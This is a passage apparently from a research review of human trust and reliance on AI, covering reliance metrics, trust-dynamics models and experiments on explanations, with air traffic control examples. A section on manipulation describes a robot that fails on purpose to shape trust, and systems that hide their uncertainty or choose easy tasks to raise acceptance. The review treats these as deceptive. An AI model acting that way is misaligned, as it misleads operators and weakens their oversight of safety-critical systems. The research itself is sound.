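| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 78 | 81 |

Alone, each controller would get 70 right and the AI would get 80. A's relative AI reliance is 11/22, or 50%, and A's relative self-reliance is 9/12, or 75%. B's figures are 91% and 25%. B is more accurate than A but follows the AI in nine of the twelve cases where B was right and the AI was wrong.

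A and B are about equally good at telling good advice from bad. A switches in 50% of the disagreements where the AI is right and 25% of those where it is wrong, while B switches in 91% and 75%. Signal detection theory measures the ability to distinguish two kinds of case separately from the general tendency to say yes. Its standard index of ability is 0.67 for A and 0.66 for B. The main difference is that B is more willing to switch, which helps as long as the AI is usually right when they disagree.

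Suppose a software update makes the AI fail on 20 of the 58 cases that it and the controllers both used to get right. The controllers' own skill and their two ratios stay the same.

| | AI alone | Controller alone | A with the AI | B with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 80 | 70 | 78 | 81 |
| After the update | 60 | 70 | 73 | 66 |

Each new AI error reduces A's number of correct answers by an average of 0.25 and B's by 0.75. Their scores are equal after six new errors, when the AI is still 74% accurate. After all 20, B would do better with the AI switched off. The accuracy scores from before the update did not indicate this problem, but B's relative self-reliance of 25% did. B might notice the errors and become more cautious, but in safety-critical work the first few could cause an accident.

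A pass mark based on accuracy can also give different results when the AI is updated. Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate if the person and the AI together outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. By this test, only B passes before the update and only A passes after it, although neither has changed how they respond to advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares people's performance with the best possible use of the information in their own predictions and the AI's. For someone who knew only the two answers in each case, the best policy would be to follow the AI in every disagreement before the update and to ignore it afterwards. This benchmark shows how much of a low score is due to the operator, but someone has to recalculate it whenever the AI changes.

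Published experiments have found similar trade-offs. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to higher relative AI reliance than explanations that listed important features, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the AI was wrong, people overruled it in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, not a reliable difference. The explanations made people somewhat more likely to follow the AI, whether or not it was right.

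Schoeffer and colleagues point out that in many real jobs, people don't give a first answer before seeing the AI's advice, and that people may cling to an answer once they have given it. For yes-or-no decisions, they instead calculate the share of cases in which a person follows correct advice as (final accuracy + share of advice followed + AI accuracy − 100%) / 2. This needs only three totals, so it works on ordinary control-room records as long as someone knows the right answers. B's final answer matches the AI's in 95 cases, so B follows correct advice in (81 + 95 + 80 − 100) / 2 = 78 cases. But the formula can't show that B would have been right in 58 of those 78 cases anyway.

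### How studies measure appropriate reliance

Raees and Papangelis searched for studies of appropriate reliance in mid-2025 and again in December 2025. From 729 search results, they selected 22 studies that measured it through behaviour. Ten measured whether people ended up following correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view. Another ten used Schemmer's approach. The remaining two measured whether the AI's influence had made decisions better or worse, which Raees and Papangelis call the dominance view. Plain accuracy was the most common measure overall, used in 16 studies.

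Papers that use different views can report very different rates of over-reliance for people who behaved identically. On the traditional view, A over-relies in 11 cases, which are the 3 where A wrongly switched and the 8 where both were wrong from the start. Schemmer's approach counts only the 3. The traditional view also counts the 58 cases where both were right as appropriate reliance, even if A never looked at the AI's answer.

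The larger problem for safety-critical work is the studies' choice of participants and tasks. Twenty of the 22 studies used lay participants, mostly recruited online, and seven used a simulated AI. Participants judged hotel reviews, identified birds and solved logic puzzles, and only a few studies involved medical decisions. Almost all measured reliance in one-off interactions, so they reveal little about how a controller relies on a program after months of use. More studies measured over-reliance than under-reliance, although under-reliance, such as ignoring a correct warning, can do as much damage.

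Most of the tasks also had one correct answer that people could accept or reject. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) links this design to earlier AI systems that output a single label. The design suits a conflict warning but not a landing sequence, where a controller might keep six of eight positions and swap the other two. The ratios would need a rule for scoring partial acceptance, and Raees and Papangelis found little work on such a rule.

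### How well stated trust predicts behaviour

Operators' stated trust only loosely predicts what they do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who reported more reliance on the AI followed its advice more often, but the correlation was 0.425, which accounts for about 18% of the variation between people. In McGrath and colleagues' first study, models that included the trust score accounted for more than 70% of the variation in people's intentions to use a system. Part of this gap is probably because "I can trust the system" and "I would follow the system's recommendation" are similar items on the same questionnaire. Good predictions of intention are therefore weak evidence that a questionnaire predicts behaviour.

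Reliance can also change while stated trust stays the same. Schemmer and colleagues had 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were fake, with help from an AI. Relative AI reliance was 29.6% among people who saw only the AI's verdict and 38.9% among those who also saw which words had influenced the verdict, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. Average trust was 4.45 and 4.40 out of 7, respectively. A trust questionnaire alone would not have shown the difference in reliance.

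*Adjust for Trust* (2025) treats trust as something an AI system could respond to during a task. It hypothesizes that showing people supporting explanations when their trust is low will reduce under-reliance without an equal increase in over-reliance. Such a system would need to measure trust accurately enough to act on it at each decision, and a correlation like 0.425 is a weak basis for that.

Like Lee and See, Schoeffer and colleagues hold that people can trust a machine without relying on it, and rely on it without trusting it. Razin and Alexander describe an extreme case from experiments on simulated emergencies, in which people followed robots to safety despite having seen them make serious mistakes. Some experiments suggest that people under stress will do this even when they don't trust the robot. A trust survey may help an air traffic authority forecast whether controllers will use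 a new program at all, but it poorly predicts whether a particular controller will accept a bad sequence at a busy moment.

### Why one score cannot show calibration

Calibration is a relation between trust and trustworthiness, so measuring trust alone can't show it. Suppose operators A and B both rate their trust in an AI at 5 out of 7 before and after an update in which its accuracy falls from 80% to 60%. At least one of each operator's ratings is presumably wrong, but the ratings can't show which, because no point on the scale corresponds to 80% or 60% accuracy.

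Researchers can vary how well the machine performs and check whether trust changes with it. McGrath and colleagues did this in their stories, and trust moved in the right direction, but they could not tell whether a fall from 4.66 to 2.66 was proportionate to the medical app's failure. Percentage estimates are more informative because researchers can check them against the AI's actual accuracy. If a controller expects the AI to be right 80% of the time, for example, that figure can be compared with how often it is right. But even a controller whose estimate is correct may not know which 20% of the AI's answers to reject, so researchers also need confidence ratings or reliance data for each case.

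Benk and Sokol note that studies often skip these steps. These studies measure how often people agree with the AI and treat the result as evidence of both calibrated trust and appropriate reliance, though time pressure alone could change the rate of agreement. Such tests also need correct answers, which researchers can supply in a laboratory but often can't in a control room. If a controller turns an aircraft away after a conflict warning, nobody finds out whether the two aircraft would have come too close, so the decision to trust the warning can't be scored as right or wrong.

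## Mathematical models of how trust changes

Mathematical models of trust are designed to estimate an operator's trust in a system from data a machine can record, mainly the system's successes and failures and the operator's actions. A running estimate is most useful when the operator is too busy to fill in a questionnaire, such as when a storm closes an approach path and an air traffic controller is using a program to help land aircraft. The program could highlight the tightest gap between aircraft if the controller trusts it too much, or show its reasons if the controller trusts it too little. It could also hand back part of the task. The models also let researchers test loose claims, such as that trust is easier to lose than to gain, by putting them in numerical form.

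### Trust against self-confidence

The early models came from a simulated pasteurisation plant with three automatic controllers, which operators could use or replace with manual control. Lee (1992) ran four experiments on the plant for *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* and found that faults affected operators' trust over several trials. Lee and his adviser Neville Moray therefore calculated trust on each trial from trust on the previous trial, the plant's recent performance and the size of recent faults.

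Trust has inertia because some of the old trust carries over from one trial to the next. Suppose half of it carries over, and a controller's opinion of the landing program drops overnight from 0.8 to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Trust would then fall from 0.8 to 0.6, 0.5 and 0.45 over the next three trials.

To predict reliance, Lee and Moray added self-confidence, or operators' confidence that they can do the task by hand. Operators tend to choose automatic control when their trust exceeds their self-confidence. Trust, self-confidence and each person's bias towards manual or automatic control together accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in use of the three controllers. This could explain why a trainee accepts the landing program's sequences while a veteran who trusts the program equally refuses them.

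The rule describes what operators do, which is not always wise. In *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process* (1992), Lee and Moray reported that operators switched to manual control when faults made automatic control impossible, but very few switched to automatic when disturbances affected manual control. The others kept manual control even when it led to a catastrophic failure. Their self-confidence may have fallen too slowly, or inertia may have kept them in the mode they were already using.

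### Why distrust can persist

Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, turned these findings into a model of a feedback loop. The operator forms a belief about how capable the automation is, and trust follows that belief with a delay:

trust now = (1 − s) × previous trust + s × current belief + random variation

The number s sets how fast trust changes. Gao and Lee used 0.5, following the earlier work. Self-confidence follows the same equation but uses the operator's belief about their own manual skill. The operator switches to manual control once self-confidence exceeds trust by a set margin, and switches back once trust exceeds self-confidence by the same margin. Without the margin, simulated operators switched back and forth constantly, whereas real operators usually stayed in one mode for a whole four-minute trial.

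In the simulation, small differences between trust and self-confidence had large effects on the chance of automatic control. A curve that Gao and Lee fitted to the output puts that chance at 61% when the two are equal, 88% when trust is 0.3 higher, and 25% when trust is 0.3 lower.

Gao and Lee compared the model with data from 24 people running a simulated orange juice plant. It accounted for 74% to 79% of the variation in the participants' use of automation, depending on the condition. This is a good fit but not a prediction, because Gao and Lee chose some of the model's settings to match the same data.

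The model's most useful result is that distrust persists when operators can see how automation performs only while they are using it. An operator who abandons it after a fault never sees that it has recovered. If the output stays visible, as on a radar display that a controller has stopped relying on, the operator can see the improvement and start using the automation again. Gao and Lee suggest that this difference may explain why trust recovered quickly in some experiments but not in others. It is also a reason for the landing program to keep displaying proposed sequences while the controller works by hand.

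### The Beta model

A simpler model needs only a record of the machine's successes and failures. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, represent trust with two running totals, *a* for evidence in the machine's favour and *b* for evidence against it:

trust = a / (a + b)

Each success adds a fixed weight to *a*, and each failure adds a different fixed weight, usually larger, to *b*. The model therefore describes an operator with four numbers: the two starting totals and the two weights. Its name comes from the Beta distribution, which gives probabilities for a quantity between 0 and 1. The model treats each trust rating as a random draw from a Beta distribution whose average is a / (a + b), and the draws vary less as the totals grow.

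Suppose a controller starts with a = 4 and b = 2, and weights each success by 1 and each failure by 3.

| Point in the sequence | a | b | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 2 | 0.67 |
| After five successes | 9 | 2 | 0.82 |
| After one failure | 9 | 5 | 0.64 |
| After fourteen more successes | 23 | 5 | 0.82 |

One failure removes more trust than five successes added, and the controller needs another fourteen successes to regain the earlier level.

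Guo and Yang designed the model to reproduce three regularities from earlier experiments. Trust depends on its previous level, failures usually affect it more than successes do, and it stabilizes with experience. For example, if the same controller had instead begun with 90 successes and 10 failures, trust would be 0.75, and another failure would lower it by only about 0.02, compared with 0.18 in the table.

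The level at which trust settles depends on the weights as well as on the machine. If *r* is the share of tasks on which the machine succeeds, trust approaches

r × success weight / (r × success weight + (1 − r) × failure weight)

With weights of 1 and 3, trust in a machine that is right 90% of the time settles at 0.75, and trust in one that is right 70% of the time settles at 0.44. This controller's trust settles below the machine's success rate however long they work together, so experience alone does not guarantee calibrated trust. The lower trust may still be reasonable, because the harm from a failure in air traffic control is far greater than the benefit from a success.

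The model also ignores the order of successes and failures, because it only adds them up. Ten failures followed by ninety successes give the same trust as ninety successes followed by ten failures, although a controller who has just watched ten failures would surely be more worried. Guo and Yang also assume that the machine's ability stays constant, although a software update can change it, and that each result is simply good or bad and known at once. The second assumption suits a drone that either detects a threat or misses it, but not a conflict warning when nobody ever learns whether it was correct.

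### How well the Beta model predicts

Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who each completed 100 trials with four simulated drones. Participants steered the drones and searched their images for threats, with help from an imperfect detector, and rated their trust after every trial. To predict one person's ratings, the model started from the values that fitted the other 38. It then adjusted them to the person's ratings on the first ten trials and to one rating in every ten after that.

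Guo and Yang's model had a typical error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for Lee and Moray's time-series model and 0.139 for OPTIMo. Guo and Yang gave the other two models only the machine's performance as input, which put OPTIMo at a disadvantage because it normally also uses the operator's behaviour. They also did not test the simple prediction that trust has stayed the same since the last rating, which might be quite accurate for people whose trust has settled.

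The model still depends on occasional trust ratings from people. Its error was 0.059 with a rating every second trial and 0.085 with one every 25 trials. A controller might be able to give a rating between busy periods, but the estimate would be most out of date during a long emergency.

The model also fits some people badly. Guo and Yang sorted participants into "Bayesian decision makers", who behaved roughly as the model predicts, "oscillators", whose trust swung widely, and "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low throughout. Four people reported almost no trust in nearly every trial. A designer worried about disuse would most want to understand the disbelievers, but the model explains little about them because it relies on successes to raise trust, and successes do not persuade them.

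### Beliefs that carry over between tasks

If both weights equal 1, the Beta model becomes Bayes' rule, the standard probability rule for revising a belief, applied to a success rate. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) compared people's estimates with this benchmark in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. They gave 240 online participants a simulated AI assistant that was right 30% of the time at checking grammar, 60% at planning travel and 90% at answering questions about pictures. Participants did ten rounds of each task. In each round, they chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

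Participants revised their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far as Bayes' rule prescribes. Someone who starts with a = 4 and b = 2 should raise an estimate of 67% by about 5 percentage points after a success, but a typical participant would raise it by about 2.5. Slow revision may protect trust from one unlucky error, but it delays the operator's response when a machine has got worse.

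Beliefs also carried over from one task to the next. For every 10 points higher that participants rated the AI at the end of one task, they rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next, before seeing it perform that task. The Beta model could keep a separate pair of totals for each task, which would allow no carry-over, or one pair for all tasks, which would allow too much. Lee and See would call this carry-over low specificity of trust. A controller impressed by a chatbot that writes good weather briefings might start out trusting the same supplier's landing sequences too much. One system's failures can also lower trust in others.

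The results support Lee and Moray's idea that trust and self-confidence compete. In a statistical model that included both, a 10-point increase in belief in the AI's accuracy raised the odds of delegating by about 21%, while a 10-point increase in self-confidence lowered them by about 14%. This pattern is one of the better-supported findings in this literature because it appears in both a simulated plant and everyday AI tasks, though neither study exposed anyone to danger.

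### Inferring trust from behaviour

Some models use an operator's decision to overrule a machine as evidence about the operator's trust. OPTIMo, which Xu and Dudek introduced in 2015, treats trust as a hidden state that the machine never observes directly. *Trust-Aware Planning* (2021) lists OPTIMo's inputs as task success or failure, whether the person intervened, reported changes in trust, and occasional ratings of trust level. At each step, the model predicts how the machine's performance has changed trust, then corrects the prediction using what the person did.

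The correction works as follows in an invented example. A model gives a 70% probability that a controller's trust in the landing program is high. It expects the controller to overrule a proposal 10% of the time if trust is high and 50% if trust is low. When the controller overrules one, the probability of high trust falls to

(0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.32

A second refusal would lower the estimate to 0.09, if trust had not changed in between. But the controller may have refused both times because a pilot had reported a sick passenger by radio. The estimate would then be wrong despite correct arithmetic, because the model has no record of the call.

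Combining different kinds of evidence may improve estimates of trust. *Trust-based Multi-Robot Symbolic Motion Planning with a Human-in-the-Loop* (2018) merges OPTIMo with Lee and Moray's time-series model so that the estimate also accounts for the joint performance of the person and the robot.

### Choosing actions with the estimate

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, also uses the estimate to choose what the machine does. It specifies the possible states of the world, including the hidden trust, how each action is likely to change them, what the machine will observe, and how good each outcome is. The machine keeps a probability for each state and selects the actions with the best expected total result over time. A landing program built this way might explain a proposal now because the explanation will make the controller more likely to accept a necessary change later.

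*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) tested this approach on clearing a table, with 201 participants in simulation and 20 working with a real robot. The robot built trust by moving low-risk objects first. It also sometimes adjusted the person's trust by failing on purpose. Failing at a low-stakes task can help if the person would otherwise let the robot handle something valuable that it is likely to break. The highest trust did not always produce the best team performance, which supports calibrating trust instead of maximising it.

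### Comparing trust with trustworthiness during use

*CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) presents a testbed that estimates a person's trust in a chatbot and the chatbot's trustworthiness, and responds when the two differ by more than a set threshold. Fifteen people used it for hiring, financial or legal tasks, producing 144 recorded steps. The trust estimate came mostly from whether participants accepted the chatbot's answers, so it measured reliance more than attitude. The trustworthiness estimate came from the judgements of a hidden observer, who also inserted flaws and corrections.

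The testbed had two problems relevant to similar systems. Its initial trustworthiness score, taken from a general-knowledge benchmark, was 0.925, while participants' initial trust averaged 0.658, so every session began with a reading of too little trust before the chatbot had answered anything. Ding and colleagues also set the lowest threshold for legal work so that it would trigger most readily there, but it triggered on 64% of legal steps and 82% of financial ones because the gaps between estimated trust and trustworthiness were smaller in legal work.

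Detecting too much trust was easier than reducing it. Estimated trust stayed the same in 21 of the 26 steps where the system showed only a standard warning to check the output. Corrections narrowed the gap between trust and the machine's score in all six cases of over-trust, but they did so by improving the answer, which raised the score. In three of the six, the person's trust rose as well. A system can therefore measure the gap without having a reliable way to close it by changing the person's trust. The sample is small and the observer chose when to intervene, so the figures do not establish what works.

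### Keeping trust sufficient

Much research on human-robot teams has focused on trust repair, or restoring trust after a failure. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026) reports mixed results. Apologies work better soon after the failure, and explanations work less well when the failure was severe. Promises have no consistent effect of their own, and no method has proved best.

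Webb and Hunt propose "trust satisficing", which means keeping trust good enough for the task. The level required changes with the situation, so a team may have too little trust even though nothing has gone wrong. A firefighter may trust a robot enough to let it map an empty building but not enough to let it choose between searching a target and helping a civilian. In Webb and Hunt's framework, the team can build trust, dampen it if the robot is becoming a poor match for the task, or reduce the trust required by giving people more control.

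Reducing the trust required is probably the most useful option in safety-critical work, because it doesn't depend on changing anyone's mind. In a storm, for example, the landing program can stop carrying out sequences and only list options. Webb and Hunt want teams to agree before a mission on when such changes happen and who is then responsible. The drawback, which Bainbridge identified, is that people receive more work just when conditions are hardest.

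The framework also needs a measure of trust that doesn't interrupt the work. Webb, Hunt and their colleagues had 22 participants each work with two mobile robots, and deliberately cut communication with the robots for part of the task. Changes in trust correlated with how closely participants' movements matched those of the robot they used most. One participant said of a robot that failed to help, "If that was a real gas leak, I'd be dead." Synchronised movement may be a useful signal of trust in search teams, but it can't be used for a controller sitting at a desk. Webb and Hunt present the framework as an outline, and nobody has yet shown that the whole framework improves a mission.

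### Whether such systems manipulate their operators

A system that chooses its actions for their effect on trust may manipulate the operator. The mathematics of a POMDP does not distinguish informing people from misleading them. If the designers measure success by how many sequences a controller accepts, and the program can raise that number by hiding its uncertainty, it will do so. The table-clearing robot was deceptive when it failed on purpose, even if the result was better teamwork.

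Manipulation of this kind also makes the past performance on which operators base their trust an unrepresentative sample. Suppose the landing program is right on 95% of easy sequences and 70% of hard ones, and it takes on only easy ones during a controller's first month. The controller will see it succeed about 95% of the time, which will encourage misuse on the first stormy day. Staged failures have the opposite effect, making the program seem less reliable than it is.

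One reply is that designers can reward team performance instead of trust, so that the system has no incentive to make people trust it too much. The table-clearing results partly support this, since the robot sometimes lowered trust. But a system can perform well and still deceive people, and a reward based on average performance may undervalue the rare case in which an operator needed the truth. Another reply is that instructors also start trainees on easy tasks. That seems acceptable when the trainee knows it, which suggests that designers should tell operators how a system selects its tasks.

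Designers can also limit what the system may do with the estimate. It could be allowed to show accurate information, correct its own output or hand over control, but not to fail on purpose or hide its uncertainty. Webb and Hunt's proposal to lower the amount of trust required fits these limits, and they leave value judgements to people. However, they also include "trust priming", which shapes people's expectations before a mission, and they call some of the available methods "trust manipulation strategies". Priming can be ordinary training, such as explaining a robot's limits in advance, but it could also exaggerate the robot's abilities.

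Ding and colleagues displayed both estimates to participants, which makes hidden influence harder. However, people who see a score for their own trust may change their ratings in response, and the researchers could not separate that effect from the effect of the chatbot's behaviour. Participants responded only weakly to the study's fixed warnings, but a system that learns from thousands of decisions which message works on which operator could be much more persuasive.

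The objection is therefore strong against a system free to use any action that works, but weaker against one that uses the estimate only to offer accurate information or return control. Another reason to rule out deliberate failures in safety-critical work is that an operator cannot tell them from real faults and may respond by switching the system off.

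## Laboratory experiments on explanations and checkable advice

Explainable AI systems give reasons for their advice so that operators can notice and reject advice based on bad reasons. For example, if the landing program puts a light aircraft close behind a heavy one because it has mistaken the light one for heavy, a controller who sees that reason can catch the mistake. Most experiments have not found that explanations help in this way. Explanations tend to make people follow the AI more often whether or not it is right, unless they also make the answer easy to check.

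### Explanations as persuasion

Early studies looked encouraging because people made better decisions with an AI that explained itself than they did alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that the AI in these studies was much better at the task than the people. In one study, people alone identified fake hotel reviews with 51.1% accuracy, the AI with 87.0%, and people helped by the AI with 74.6%. Anything that made these people agree with the AI more often would have raised their accuracy, and using the AI's answers alone would have raised it further.

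Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school entrance test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions, within three points of what people scored alone in pilot tests. Participants either worked alone, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, or saw both of these and an explanation, with about 100 people in each condition. The explanations highlighted influential words or phrases in the reviews and gave a short written argument for the logic questions.

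People working with the AI were more accurate than either people or the AI alone on all three tasks, which used beer reviews, book reviews and logic questions. Adding explanations to the AI's confidence score did not significantly improve their accuracy. With beer reviews, people alone scored 82%, those who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw highlighted words scored 88%. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people less accurate when the AI was wrong. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could easily spot the AI's mistakes.

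Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining the second most likely answer when the AI was unsure. People then agreed less often with doubtful answers, but their accuracy did not improve significantly, perhaps because they could doubt an answer without being able to work out the right one.

### Making people think first

One response is to design interfaces that make people think before they accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs, called cognitive forcing functions. Their 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of meals. Some participants saw its advice and explanation immediately. Others had to ask for the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their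 own answer first.

The table shows how often participants chose the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

On the meals the AI got wrong, immediate advice cut people's accuracy from 49% to 8%. The forcing designs recovered a little under half of that loss but hardly changed overall accuracy, because participants also made less use of good advice. The figures imply that accuracy on the meals the AI got right fell from about 72% to 67%. This trade-off might still be worthwhile in air traffic control, where rejecting a good landing sequence usually causes delay but accepting an unsafe one could cause a collision, though a thirty-second wait for advice would be too long when a controller has only twenty seconds to decide.

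Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and those who trusted the AI more did worse when it was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues also report that forcing helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than it helped others in choosing both the ingredient to remove and its best replacement. For choosing the ingredient to remove alone, the gains when the AI was wrong were similar, at 21 points for people who enjoy such thinking and 17 for the rest.

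### Lowering the cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from a correct answer, so they have little reason to check an explanation if that takes as much effort as solving the problem themselves. They tested this in five experiments with 731 online participants, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path, which passed through a wall whenever the answer was wrong.

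In the first experiment, 340 people worked on mazes of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. The highlighted path made no difference in the smallest mazes, which people could easily solve themselves. In the largest, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they saw the path. Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted the same result for the medium mazes but did not find it. They suggest these mazes weren't hard enough, which is plausible, but they came up with this explanation after seeing the results.

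Other experiments varied the explanation and the reward. Written directions, such as "left, up, right", worked no better than no explanation, because people had to trace them through the maze. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, the 15 people who saw it accepted no wrong answers. In another experiment, 114 people earned either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct maze and accepted fewer wrong answers at the higher rate. Participants in the final experiment valued explanations more when the mazes were harder and the explanations were easier to follow.

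### The verification theory

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, turned this idea into a general theory of when explanations help. They argue that to do better than the AI alone, a person has to reject some of its wrong answers while keeping most of its right ones. That requires some way of telling whether the answer in the current case is right, which the AI's overall track record can't provide. The person could solve the problem independently, but then the advice would save no work. They conclude that an explanation helps only to the extent that it makes checking the answer easier than solving the problem.

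Most explanations are designed to describe how the AI reached its answer, not to help people check it. For example, they might highlight the words that led it to classify a film review as positive. But an AI can have a plausible reason for a wrong answer or a bad reason for a right one. An explanation can also be useful without describing how the AI worked. A person can check a highlighted path through a maze just as easily if the AI found the exit by some other method.

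Even a poor AI can help if its answers are easy to check. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, a person can sort images into 1,000 categories with 80% accuracy, while the AI manages only 10%. Suppose the AI's explanations let the person recognise every correct answer. The person accepts those and solves the rest alone, so the expected accuracy is

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82

Fok and Weld compare such tasks with NP-complete problems. No known method solves every large case of these problems efficiently, but a proposed solution is quick to check. One example is colouring a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring regions match. A map of 20 regions can be coloured in about 3.5 billion ways, but checking one of them only requires looking at each border once. Similarly, solving a maze may mean exploring many dead ends, while checking a path only means following it.

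Such checks cannot always show whether the advice is right. A path that crosses a wall proves that the explanation is wrong, but another route might still lead to the same exit. If the task is instead to find the nearest of three exits, a path to one of them is not enough to check the answer. Fok and Weld expect that showing the shortest path to each exit would help, but people would still have to trust that those paths were the shortest.

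To support the theory, Fok and Weld tabulated 29 results from published experiments. They recorded whether the explanations let people check the answer, and whether people working with the AI outperformed both the AI alone and people alone.

| Could people check the answer using the explanation? | Outperformed both | Outperformed both, but also did so without explanations | Did not outperform both |
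|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| No | 0 | 3 | 21 |

The pattern fits the theory perfectly, but Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves after the results were known. Whether people can check an answer is also a matter of degree, so they could have classified some explanations differently. One of the five successes, a quiz study, is doubtful because Bansal and colleagues, who included Fok and Weld, had earlier listed it as a case where the AI did better alone. The maze experiments are stronger evidence because the researchers changed how hard the answers were to check, and people's behaviour changed as the theory predicts.

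### Predicting reoffending

The theory implies that explanations will not help people outperform an AI on tasks where they cannot quickly check its answer. Suppose a program advises a judge that a defendant is likely to reoffend, and lists the defendant's age and previous arrests as the main reasons. The judge can check the age and the arrests, but not the prediction, because what the defendant will do also depends on events nobody can foresee. Fok and Weld's table includes three results on predicting reoffending and one on pretrial detention. None of the four showed people with explanations outperforming both the AI and people working alone.

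This is consistent with the theory but a weak test of it. When chance largely determines the outcome, many of the AI's errors are impossible to detect in advance, so almost any theory would predict that people struggle to correct them.

Such tasks also expose a problem with the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which depends on whether the AI turns out to be right. If two defendants have identical records and only one reoffends, the same prediction will be right for one and wrong for the other. A judge who follows it both times will have relied on it appropriately once and inappropriately once. Fok and Weld, who make this point with loan applicants, propose instead asking whether the person followed the AI when it was more likely to be right than they were, and their own judgment when it was not, given what was known at the time. By this standard, a controller who acts on a reliable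 conflict warning has relied on it appropriately even if the aircraft would have passed safely.

One objection to the theory is that an explanation can expose a faulty AI without verifying any particular answer. If a program diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung, a radiologist has good reason to doubt the program. Fok and Weld accept this but think such obvious faults are rare. They also limit the theory to single decisions and concede that accurate explanations may help people learn an AI's strengths and weaknesses over time. This limitation is significant for air traffic control, where a controller might use the same program for years.

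Another difficulty is that checking requires knowledge. Anyone can see that a path crosses a wall, but only a trained controller can judge whether a gap between two aircraft is safe. Explanations that don't help online workers might therefore help professionals, which would be consistent with the theory.

### Showing plans and forecasts

Researchers on human-autonomy teams have taken a broader approach to transparency. In 2014, Jessie Chen and her colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed a model based on situation awareness, which is an operator's understanding of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. As *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020) describes it, the model has three levels of information:

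- Level 1 is the system's current goal, state and intended action. The landing program might show that it is about to move one aircraft ahead of another.
- Level 2 is the reasoning behind the action and the constraints on it, such as a storm that will soon close one approach path.
- Level 3 is the expected outcome, the chance of failure and the uncertainty in the forecast. The program might predict that the change will save four minutes, unless the storm arrives early.

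The verification theory suggests that these levels differ in value. A clear display of the proposed order lets a controller check the spacing at once. The controller can check a forecast only later, by comparing it with what happens, and so learn how far to trust the next one. A reason helps if the controller can check it independently, for instance on the weather radar.

In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023), operators who could see the information behind a mission-planning AI's proposed trajectories had a higher workload but were less likely to rely on the AI too much. Seeing this information also improved team performance when the AI was unreliable. Letting operators interact more with the proposed solution increased workload and reduced both trust and shared awareness of the situation when the AI was fully reliable.

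*Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (2020) examined displays for operators who direct large groups of robots. The results did not support the researchers' hypothesis that one combination of display and control method would improve situation awareness and reduce workload. Accuracy varied with the kind of awareness tested, and workload varied with the kind of effort measured. Neither experiment added Chen's three levels one at a time, so neither can show which level helps.

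Extra information also takes time to read. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), persuasive explanations made response times longer and more variable without improving average accuracy. For a controller with a fixed deadline, the variation may be as much of a problem as the average delay.

### When people with AI do better than either alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

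The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better at the task alone. The combination outperformed both by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. One research group found both patterns with the same experimental design. When the task was classifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. When it was spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%.

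Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This fits the verification theory, since people who know a task well can check answers that others can't. A simpler factor, the gap in skill between the person and the AI, probably contributes too. When the AI is much better, most of the person's corrections will be wrong unless the person can reliably pick out the AI's errors.

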